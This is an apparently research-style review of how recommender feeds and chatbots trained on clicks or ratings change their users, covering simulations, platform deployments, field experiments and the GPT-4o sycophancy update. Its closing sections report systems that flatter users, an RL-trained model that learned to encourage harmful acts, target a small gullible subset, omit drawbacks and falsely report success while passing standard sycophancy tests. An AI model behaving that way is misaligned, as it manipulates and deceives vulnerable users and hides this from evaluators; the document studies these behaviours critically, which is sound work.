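Drift can produce the same result. Suppose the next-click system occasionally shows A to check its estimates. After four such showings, the user clicks A with probability 0.606, so the system switches to A when it retrains and stays there, even though its objective never rewarded changing the user's taste. The two systems end up with the same feed and nearly the same user, but they differ at the start, when the planner shows A even though B would get more clicks at that point. Shortening the planning horizon would therefore remove the incentive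 to change the user, but it wouldn't prevent drift.

(The extra clicks on A could also come from a change of belief about what A offers, not a preference shift.)

### Drift in feeds that do not plan

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user with some level of interest in each of 100 items. A feed showed the user five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. For about half the items, a click raised the user's interest and ignoring the item lowered it, so likes and dislikes reinforced themselves. For the rest, a click lowered interest and ignoring the item raised it, which pulled interest back towards the middle. They call the loop degenerate if interests end up arbitrarily far from where they began.

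One feed had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed the top five matches. It pushed interests towards extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to estimate them from clicks. Random recommendations also moved interests, but the most slowly. The feed with exact data optimised only for the next click, so all the change it caused was drift, and its accuracy made the drift faster.

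Another feed, which picked the items with the strongest self-reinforcement, was the fastest of all. Jiang and colleagues say it also maximises long-run engagement, which would give a recommender a clear incentive to change its users. That can't be right in general, because this feed ignored whether the user liked the items. If the user initially dislikes a self-reinforcing item, each showing tends to deepen the dislike, and the user eventually stops clicking.

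In one of their theorems, interest eventually passes any limit under very mild conditions. But even an interest that keeps returning to the middle can meet those conditions, because over unlimited time a rare run of luck will carry it past any limit. Their stronger theorem, in which interest leaves the middle for good, assumes a steady push away from it.

The suggested remedies are continual random exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least steadily, so that the feed never has to keep repeating the same item forever. In the simulation, however, a little randomness made things worse because it helped the well-informed feed find items that reinforced themselves faster. The occasional showings of A had the same effect in the two-item example.

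Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed how a common learning algorithm that assumes users' preferences are fixed behaves when those preferences move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the algorithm still learned the preferences correctly, so an engineer who checked only its predictions would have no reason to suspect that it was also changing users' preferences. Versions that explored less could polarise users.

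A model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, makes high satisfaction almost too easy to achieve. They represent a user's preferences as an arrow $p$ and an item as an arrow $q$, both of length 1. The user's liking for the item is $p^\top q$, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point apart. After each recommendation,

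$$p_{\text{new}}\propto p+\eta\,(p^\top q)\,q$$

so the user moves towards items they like and away from items they dislike. It follows that if a feed repeats one item, the tangent of the angle between the two arrows shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta$ each time. With $\eta=0.1$, a user who starts 80 degrees from an item, and so barely likes it (0.17), likes it at 0.76 after 20 showings and at almost 1 after 50.

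A recommender in this world only needs to find something the user doesn't dislike and keep showing it. Its ratings will soon be nearly perfect, just as high as if it had searched carefully for what the user originally wanted. Dean and Morgenstern therefore turn to the harder goal of recommending things people like while leaving their preferences roughly where they were. Their method mixes items whose effects on the user's preferences cancel out, such as one 30 degrees to the left of those preferences and one 30 degrees to the right. This requires a varied enough set of items and a good estimate of the user's starting preferences. They give conditions under which a recommender can estimate those preferences from the user's reactions, even though each recommendation it makes to learn them also shifts them slightly.

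### How training can expose an incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a system meant to optimise only for the present can come to act on an incentive to change its users. In their terms, an incentive exists if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and it is hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. The next-click system in the two-item example has a hidden incentive to show A.

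They tested this with a simple game that a learner plays against its own previous choice. A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on its current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then kept the reward the same but added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. With this loop the learners often cooperated, because it kept the learners that scored well, and those that had cooperated earlier were scoring higher as a result.

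This can also happen without an outer loop. For example, a simple algorithm set to ignore the future completely kept cooperating in three of five runs. Because it tended to repeat its choices, it credited each new act of cooperation with points that its previous cooperation had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed. Whenever a type of article took the top position, users became more interested in that type, and how often they returned depended on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the feed's predictions more accurate and changed users faster. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, it changed users more than ordinary training did only if the learners were right more than 60 percent of the time.

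The user base usually shrank to a single type of person within a few hundred steps. Driving away people who are hard to predict is another way for a feed to raise its average click rate. Anyone who studies only that average could mistake their departure for a change in the preferences of those who stayed.

As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own earlier choices. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news feed.

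*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems that explicitly plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. When the reward is clicks, one way to get more of them is to change the user's interests through recommendations, so that the user clicks more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Their test is whether the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

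The 20-step planner in the two-item example fails this test because it would show B in such a world. The next-click system also fails, because it would return to B after four trial showings of A. The test detects that a system's behaviour depends on changes in its users, but separating incentive from drift requires further evidence, such as the system giving up early clicks.

The system trained on their simulated feed does make that sacrifice. The feed shows a user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. With left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. It then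 showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, before switching to left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to shift centrists, because nothing it showed could change them.

A much cruder feed, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system settled on polarising people every time they retrained it, although harmless policies did similarly well. It also means that a company in this simulation could forbid the polarising policy and lose few clicks. The researchers deliberately used a basic algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, so the result is weak evidence of how readily a commercial system would learn to polarise people.

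### Estimating a shift before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a feed, designers predict how it would change its users. A neural network learns from records of what people saw and chose, then simulates how the same people would respond to a new feed.

Designers also need to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good and bad changes. They list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat anything far from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all. The other, which they call natural, is the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations. They then train the feed to maximise

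$$\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

where $\hat r(u)$ is the value of the chosen items to someone with preferences $u$. The first term is ordinary engagement. The others count how much the same items would have been worth to the user as they were at the start, and as a random feed would have left them. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are for the designers to set.

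The researchers tested this on simulated users who become more predictable, and so engage more, if their preferences move to a certain region. With the three terms weighted equally, the totals were as follows:

| Feed | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
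| Long-term planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by showing people things their earlier selves would have found worthless. The penalty reversed this, but it also reduced engagement under long-term planning by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

Those feeds trained on the simulated users directly, and the scores used the users' true preferences. When the researchers had to estimate preferences from behaviour, they still ranked the penalised feed above the unpenalised one, but they overestimated the value of the harmful feed. They scored it at 2.05 by natural preferences instead of −1.09, so a designer who rejected only feeds with negative scores would have approved it.

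The two-item example shows a weakness in the natural baseline. Twenty showings of A are worth 14.7 clicks by the changed user's preferences but only 8 by their initial preferences. A random feed would also raise the user's liking for A, because it would show A about half the time. By the natural baseline, the 20 showings are therefore worth 12.3 clicks, slightly more than the 12 from B, so the planner's choice would pass if this were the only standard. B has the higher total, 36 to 35, only because the total also counts the user's initial preferences. But initial preferences are a poor standard over the long run, because people have good reasons to change, and Carroll and colleagues don't want feeds that prevent change.

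### Users who hold back

People can also respond to a feed's influence by using it less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user with an opinion between −1 and 1. The opinion moves towards each item the user consumes, and moves back towards where it started each time they skip one. In the main example, the user starts at −1 and the platform always recommends content at 1.

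A user who clicks everything ends up with an opinion of about 0.4. One who gradually stops clicking returns to −1 but gets nothing more from the platform. A third user takes recommendations in blocks of eight. Whenever a block ends with their opinion more than 0.1 from its starting point, they make three fewer clicks in the next block. This user does best of the three on a score that rewards consumption and penalises lasting change.

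According to the model's formulas, the third user settles at two clicks in every eight items. Those two clicks move the opinion from −1 to about 0.3, and it returns while the user skips the other six. The user counts as stable because they check only at the end of each block. The recovery also depends on the assumption that opinions return to their starting values on their own. If an increased liking for A lasts, as in the two-item example, skipping A stops the change but doesn't reverse it.

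The platform earns less from users who hold back, but in this model it never reacts to their resistance. A real company might respond with milder content that people are less inclined to skip. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave that case to future work.

### Six rules for how tastes move

Each of these models needs a rule for how recommendations change people, and the rules differ. For example, they differ on what happens to a left-wing user when a feed keeps showing them right-wing articles.

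| Model | What happens to the user |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mostly ignores the articles and loses further interest, if the topic is self-reinforcing |
| Krueger and colleagues | Becomes more interested in right-wing articles |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Becomes likelier to click left-wing articles |
| Carroll and colleagues | Tends towards preferences that the expected supply of right-wing articles would satisfy |
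| Dean and Morgenstern | Moves further away from articles they dislike |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Moves to the right for as long as they keep clicking |

Any of these rules might be true of some people some of the time, but a simulated planner will exploit whichever one the researchers gave it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system showed people the opposing side because their rule rewarded doing so. Under Krueger and colleagues' rule, the same tactic would have made left-wing users more interested in right-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research about exposure to opposing views, but simplified it heavily. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their simulation can't show which of these a real feed would change.

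The planner's choice depends on the size of the effect as well as its direction. If each showing of A closed 4 percent of the gap instead of 10 percent, 20 showings would bring 11.6 clicks, and the planner would stay with B. Dean and Morgenstern note that people get bored with very similar content. If that happened with A, repeating it would bring even fewer clicks. The simulations show that recommenders trained in certain ways will exploit a large enough effect where one exists, but experiments on users are needed to find out whether real feeds have such an effect.

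### How far ahead deployed feeds plan

For a recommender to have an incentive to change tastes, it must also give credit for effects that arrive later. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, reports that large recommenders commonly rank items by the immediate response they predict, and that reinforcement learning remains rare at that scale. The paper's own system plans over a single session. In a live test on a video platform, it raised the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.8 percent. It had trained on simulated users whose recent views and reactions changed during a session but whose general profile stayed the same. It could therefore learn to increase engagement within a session, but had little chance to learn to change someone's tastes over months.

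*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), another paper from Pinterest, describes a ranking model that also predicts whether people will return to an image they save, on the same day or within a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by roughly 1 percent. Because the model is trained to predict behavior up to a week later, it can credit an item for a lasting effect on the user, but it doesn't plan a series of items to produce one.

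*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looked for behaviour within a session that predicts more regular use over the following two weeks, such as saving images and exploring related ones in depth. Pinterest then trained its ranking models to predict that behaviour. It doesn't train them directly on whether people return because returns are infrequent and come late, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them.

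One of Pinterest's rewards comes close to crediting the system for changing its users. It doubles the training weight of images that people engaged with but that resemble none of their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 percent. The reward favours broader tastes, whereas the feeds in Jiang and colleagues' simulation narrowed them. But an interest that is new to Pinterest's records may be one the person already had and never pursued there, so the result doesn't show that anyone's preferences shifted.

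A system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou has the longest horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how it is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the lasting value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. The company used it for 20 percent of users on two services. Revenue rose by 38.6 percent on the live-streaming service, where viewers can send creators paid gifts. On the short-video feed, watch time rose by 0.13 percent and weekly retention by 0.02 percent. Long-horizon training is already in commercial use, but we can't tell from these measures whether viewers' tastes changed or the system got better at matching them with creators they would have liked anyway.

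Even when a company's models look only one session ahead, its engineers test versions of the feed for weeks and keep those that bring people back, much as population-based training keeps the learners with the best scores. Wang and colleagues first penalised images that people opened for less than a second. The early results were good, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less, so the team changed the rule for those users. The same kind of testing would also tend to keep a version that brought people back by changing their tastes, even though no model in the feed had planned the change.

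## Experiments on recommender feeds and their users

Experiments on people can show how much real feeds change their users. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a feed and compare the groups days or months later. They may find changes in consumption (what people see, click and spend time on) or in attitudes, such as opinions about a news event or feelings about a political party. Changes in preferences are harder to detect. Most of the large experiments took place around American elections and measured consumption and political attitudes.

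### What people see and how long they stay

Ranking has large, quick effects on consumption. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Time on Facebook fell by 21 percent. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* compares this with an earlier guess of 8 percent, and suggests that people may have kept drifting away over the months of the experiment, which a shorter test would have missed.

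Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept Facebook's ranking but pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. These sources then supplied 36 percent of what users saw, compared with 54 percent in the control group. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, and only a little came from the other side.

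*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that each user would see in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20 percent more likely to appear in it, and liberal posts 3 percent more likely.

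Outside researchers can build their own rankings for Bluesky, a smaller network. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 users. A feed designed to maximise engagement increased moral outrage and political content, relative to a chronological feed, by about 37 percent before the 2024 presidential election and by nearly 80 percent after it.

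A less provocative feed can keep its audience. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. Its five rankings favoured material such as constructive posts, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking apparently did not maximise the time these people spent on the site, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked.

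Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. One of the YouTube studies used bots in place of people, so it could show what the recommender offered but not whether it changed users' opinions.

### Opinions and feelings about the other party

Attitudes moved much less than consumption, and some did not move at all. Many of the experiments measured affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and taking the difference.

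In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up some people's feeds and down others'. Stray and colleagues put the resulting fall in polarisation at 2.1 points.

| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Change in attitudes |
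|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 44,000, three months | Newest posts first | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377, three months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected on eight measures |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256, ten days | Hostile posts moved up or down | Polarisation 2.1 points lower when moved down |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206, seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
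| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759, seven weeks | Algorithm switched off | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, up to six months | Five alternative rankings | Polarisation 1.5 points lower |
| Northwestern University | 2,000, eight weeks | Ranking by engagement | Other users seem more hostile |

The fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues found equals 0.027 standard deviations on their full index, enough to move someone from the exact middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 49th percentile. A small real effect is more likely than a fluke. If no ranking had any effect and the ten main outcomes they tested were independent, at least one would pass the 5 percent threshold for significance about 40 percent of the time, but three passed. All five rankings also moved polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the fall is close to what Piccardi and colleagues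 found.

The researchers had set the goal of reducing polarisation, and the ranking that added news reduced it most, by 0.044 standard deviations. But people in that group reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations, and did no better on a test of news knowledge.

Feeds can also change what people believe about each other. On Bluesky, people using the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four laboratory studies with 7,295 people, in which ranking a simulated feed by engagement also distorted people's sense of what was normal.

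These are beliefs about other people's standards, and someone can be wrong about those while keeping their own. The two are easy to confuse. In the peer-review file for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026), the paper behind the Bluesky results, a referee of the original plan pointed out that people asked how appropriate a hostile post is might answer for themselves or for everyone else. The feed might also change the real standard. If toxic posts became more acceptable to everyone and people noticed, their estimates of other people's standards would stay accurate while the whole group's standard shifted.

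### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching in either direction. About three quarters of their participants used the algorithmic feed before the study, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people from both groups to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks.

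| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Call the investigations of Trump unacceptable | Hold anti-Zelensky views | Follow a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had an effect of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off comparison included three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the null result. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, which by a rough calculation from the published figures is almost three times its standard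 error. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or the party people identified with.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts that people follow. Participants who moved to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. If they had switched back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it. The algorithm therefore still affects what users see after they switch it off, because they keep following accounts they chose while using it.

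That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence that its effects last comes from people who had been using it all along. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than this group. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could still matter. Opinions may also last without reminders, as when someone the feed has persuaded about Ukraine stays persuaded without seeing another post about it.

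To separate these explanations, researchers could give newcomers the algorithm for seven weeks, turn it off, and restore the old follow lists for half of them. If only that half returned to their earlier opinions, the changes to the follow lists would explain why the other half did not.

The results also don't show whether anyone's preferences changed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed gave higher priority to inflation, immigration and crime, but this could reflect a change in what they believed rather than what they wanted. Someone who sees more posts about crime may conclude that there is more of it, and want safety as much as before. Similarly, a person who follows a new account may have developed a new taste or only discovered that the account exists. Researchers could give both groups the same crime figures and ask for their priorities again. If the groups still differed, that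 would be better evidence of a preference shift, though not proof.

### The dispute over the 2020 experiments

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's normal ranking, but the normal ranking changed during their study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Without mentioning these changes, the original paper reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, which readers could take as evidence that the algorithm normally limits such content.

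Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the experiment. A rough correction is possible. If untrustworthy content had a share of 100 units in the chronological feed, it had 59.1 in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had cut that figure by 24 percent throughout, it would otherwise have been

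$$\frac{59.1}{1-0.24}\approx 78$$

The algorithm's advantage would then shrink from 41 percent to 22 percent. The true correction is probably smaller because the changes did not cover the whole experiment, but the two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues are right that the published figure does not describe Facebook's ordinary feed, but their numbers don't show that the ordinary feed was worse than the chronological one.

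The original team had conceded in its paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and responded to the criticism with a letter in *Science*. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two members of the original team, objects that none of the original publications mentioned the changes and that relying on a company's own data and classifiers makes findings hard to check.

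The criticism also affects the null results on attitudes. If the emergency changes made the control group's feed calmer than usual, the experiment was less likely to detect harm from the usual feed. The criticism probably matters less for the like-minded experiment, where both groups used Facebook's algorithmic ranking. A company that knows researchers are studying its feed can change the feed during the study. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, but they note that X could still have changed its algorithm without their knowledge.

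### What a null result over weeks can exclude

Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, which excludes the idea that cutting like-minded content by a third would quickly transform people's politics. The result doesn't contradict that of Stray and colleagues, because the effects they found are only a fraction of that size.

Small effects require very large samples. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations is about

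$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.12 takes about 1,100 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.03 takes nearly 18,000. Surveying the same people before and after reduces these numbers. The referee who questioned the wording of the Bluesky survey also raised the problem of sample size, citing an earlier experiment on news and polarisation that had 17,635 people and found an effect of only 0.03 to 0.06.

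The changes to people's feeds may also have been too small to shift attitudes, even if political content has a strong effect. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, and a little over half of those came from like-minded sources. If the one-third cut in like-minded content applied equally to political and other posts, it removed roughly one political post from every 80 items in the feed.

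Time is another limit. Suppose that a feed would eventually shift people's attitudes by half a standard deviation, and that each week they move 2 percent of the remaining distance. After 12 weeks the shift is

$$0.5\times(1-0.98^{12})\approx0.11$$

which a study like that of Nyhan and colleagues could miss. After two years it would be 0.44. Stray and colleagues suspect that their six months were long enough for the effects to level off, because users usually adjust to changes in a platform within about three months. That may hold for habits such as time spent, but opinions could take longer.

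Finally, removing something from a feed does not measure the effect of introducing it. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) imagine asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would remain just as fluent, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. What people learn can persist after its source is removed, as it can during a washout in a motor experiment. Most experiments on feeds also take something away, partly for ethical reasons. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, reduced like-minded content because increasing it might have done harm. The X experiment is valuable because some of its participants were new to the algorithm. It suggests that the 2020 studies, which took the algorithm away from people who already had it, could have found no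 effect even if the algorithm had changed those people years earlier.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether are also hard to interpret. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe two in which people deactivated Facebook. One found less polarisation afterwards, and the other found more animosity towards other groups.

### Effects that pass through other people

An experiment on individuals compares people who have an altered feed with people who have the normal one, which relies on neither group affecting the other. On a social network the groups do affect each other, because someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. The algorithm therefore influences what both groups see, and the difference between them is smaller than the difference between what would happen if everyone had the algorithm and if no one did.

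A larger omission is how creators respond to the ranking. Suppose a fifth of all posts express outrage, and an engagement ranking shows them 1.5 times as often, so they fill 30 percent of people's feeds. Researchers give 1 percent of users a neutral ranking, and the figure for those users falls to 20 percent. Creators don't notice, because outrage still gets extra reach among the other 99 percent of users. If the platform gave everyone the neutral ranking, outrage would no longer bring extra readers, and creators might cut it to 12 percent of their posts. In that case, the full policy would reduce outrage in feeds by 18 percentage points, but the experiment would have found a reduction of only 10.

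Kevin Munger argues in his newsletter *Never Met a Science* that even the huge Meta experiments could not address the most important questions, because they could not vary a platform's history or its effects on the people who make the content. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new incentives.

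They may be right, but creators can also adapt in unhelpful ways. The rankings rely on software that scores posts for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the scores are proxies for those qualities. If reach depended on the scores, creators would have the same reason to study the software as spammers have to study spam filters, and some would learn to write hostile posts that score well. The effect across a whole platform could then be smaller than the experiment found. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomise whole communities that have little contact with each other, or introduce a ranking in some countries before others and track what creators post.

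### How users shape their own feeds

Users influence the feed as well. On X, for example, the algorithm suggested accounts, people followed some of them, and those follows then determined part of what both the algorithmic and chronological feeds could show. People who had selected the chronological feed before the experiment had exerted more control, since X used the algorithmic one by default.

Some evidence also suggests that users resist changes they didn't ask for. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, people engaged with it less in total but engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw. A recommender trained on those reactions would have learned to bring such posts back. But users may not have been resisting deliberately. If the remaining posts were the most appealing ones, people would have engaged with a larger share of them anyway.

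Neither result shows strategic behaviour, in which people choose their clicks to influence later recommendations. Someone who enjoys a silly video but scrolls past it to keep similar ones out of their feed is acting as a leader in the game-theoretic sense. A system trained on the click record would underestimate how much that person liked the video. To test for strategic behaviour cleanly, researchers can show everyone the same posts but vary what they tell people about the signals the feed learns from. If people told that it counts likes become choosier about liking posts, and people told that it counts viewing time skip sooner, they are trying to steer the feed.

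A "not interested" button gives people control only if the feed responds to it. Testing this requires comparing accounts that use the button with matched accounts that don't.

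## Language models trained on human ratings

Developers can use thumbs-up ratings on a chatbot's answers much as they can use clicks in a feed, training the next version of the system to get more of them. But people who rate an answer are also judging its quality, and they often favour answers that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, flattering and affirming users even when they are wrong.

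Raters may have favored flattery from the start, and training fits the model to that preference. Alternatively, the model's answers may change the raters, who then approve of answers they would once have rated poorly.

Picture a rater who sees two equally good answers, one flattering and one blunt, and picks the flattering one 60 percent of the time. The usual reward model turns that into a lead of 0.41 points. In the standard form of the training, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the odds that the trained model flatters are

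$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{0.41/\beta}$$

If the model is equally likely to flatter or not at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends up flattering 98 percent of the time, even though the rater has not changed.

Six months later, the rater might pick the same flattering answer over the same blunt one 70 percent of the time. That would suggest that her standards had changed, but retraining the model on her new ratings would only raise its rate from 98 percent to almost 100. Researchers therefore have to test the raters as well as the model to find out whether the raters have changed.

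### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

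The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. In this example, the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.4. If user ratings have a fifth of the total weight, flattery has a net score of −0.16. If they have half, the net score rises to +0.05, and training starts to encourage flattery.

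OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. That response was a poor check on the training because it was measured partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also supplied the new reward.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode lasted only days, which left little time for users' standards to change, so the more likely explanation is that users already liked being agreed with.

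### Training on simulated users

Researchers can rule out a change in the raters by using simulated users, because the software simulating them follows the same instructions in every round. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to study training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. In each round, they collected conversations, had a language model rate them as a user might, and trained Llama on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

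In one setting, users described a personal problem and a strong wish to do something harmful, and they approved of answers that supported them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied. Where users could not see what the software had done for them, training also produced false reports of success.

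Another group of users were undecided about a risky act. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that training can favour answers that change what users do, even when the way they rate answers stays the same.

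The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users with personal problems susceptible to harmful encouragement, and gave those users traits that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. This could win approval from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent. Standard sycophancy tests showed no change, which is unsurprising because they measure average behaviour on general prompts.

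Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer, so it can only adapt to weaknesses that many raters share. The researchers also wrote the simulated users' weaknesses themselves, so the results matter only if some real people rate answers similarly.

### How sycophantic models are now

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They gave the models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models still sided with these writers 51 percent of the time, and they endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts.

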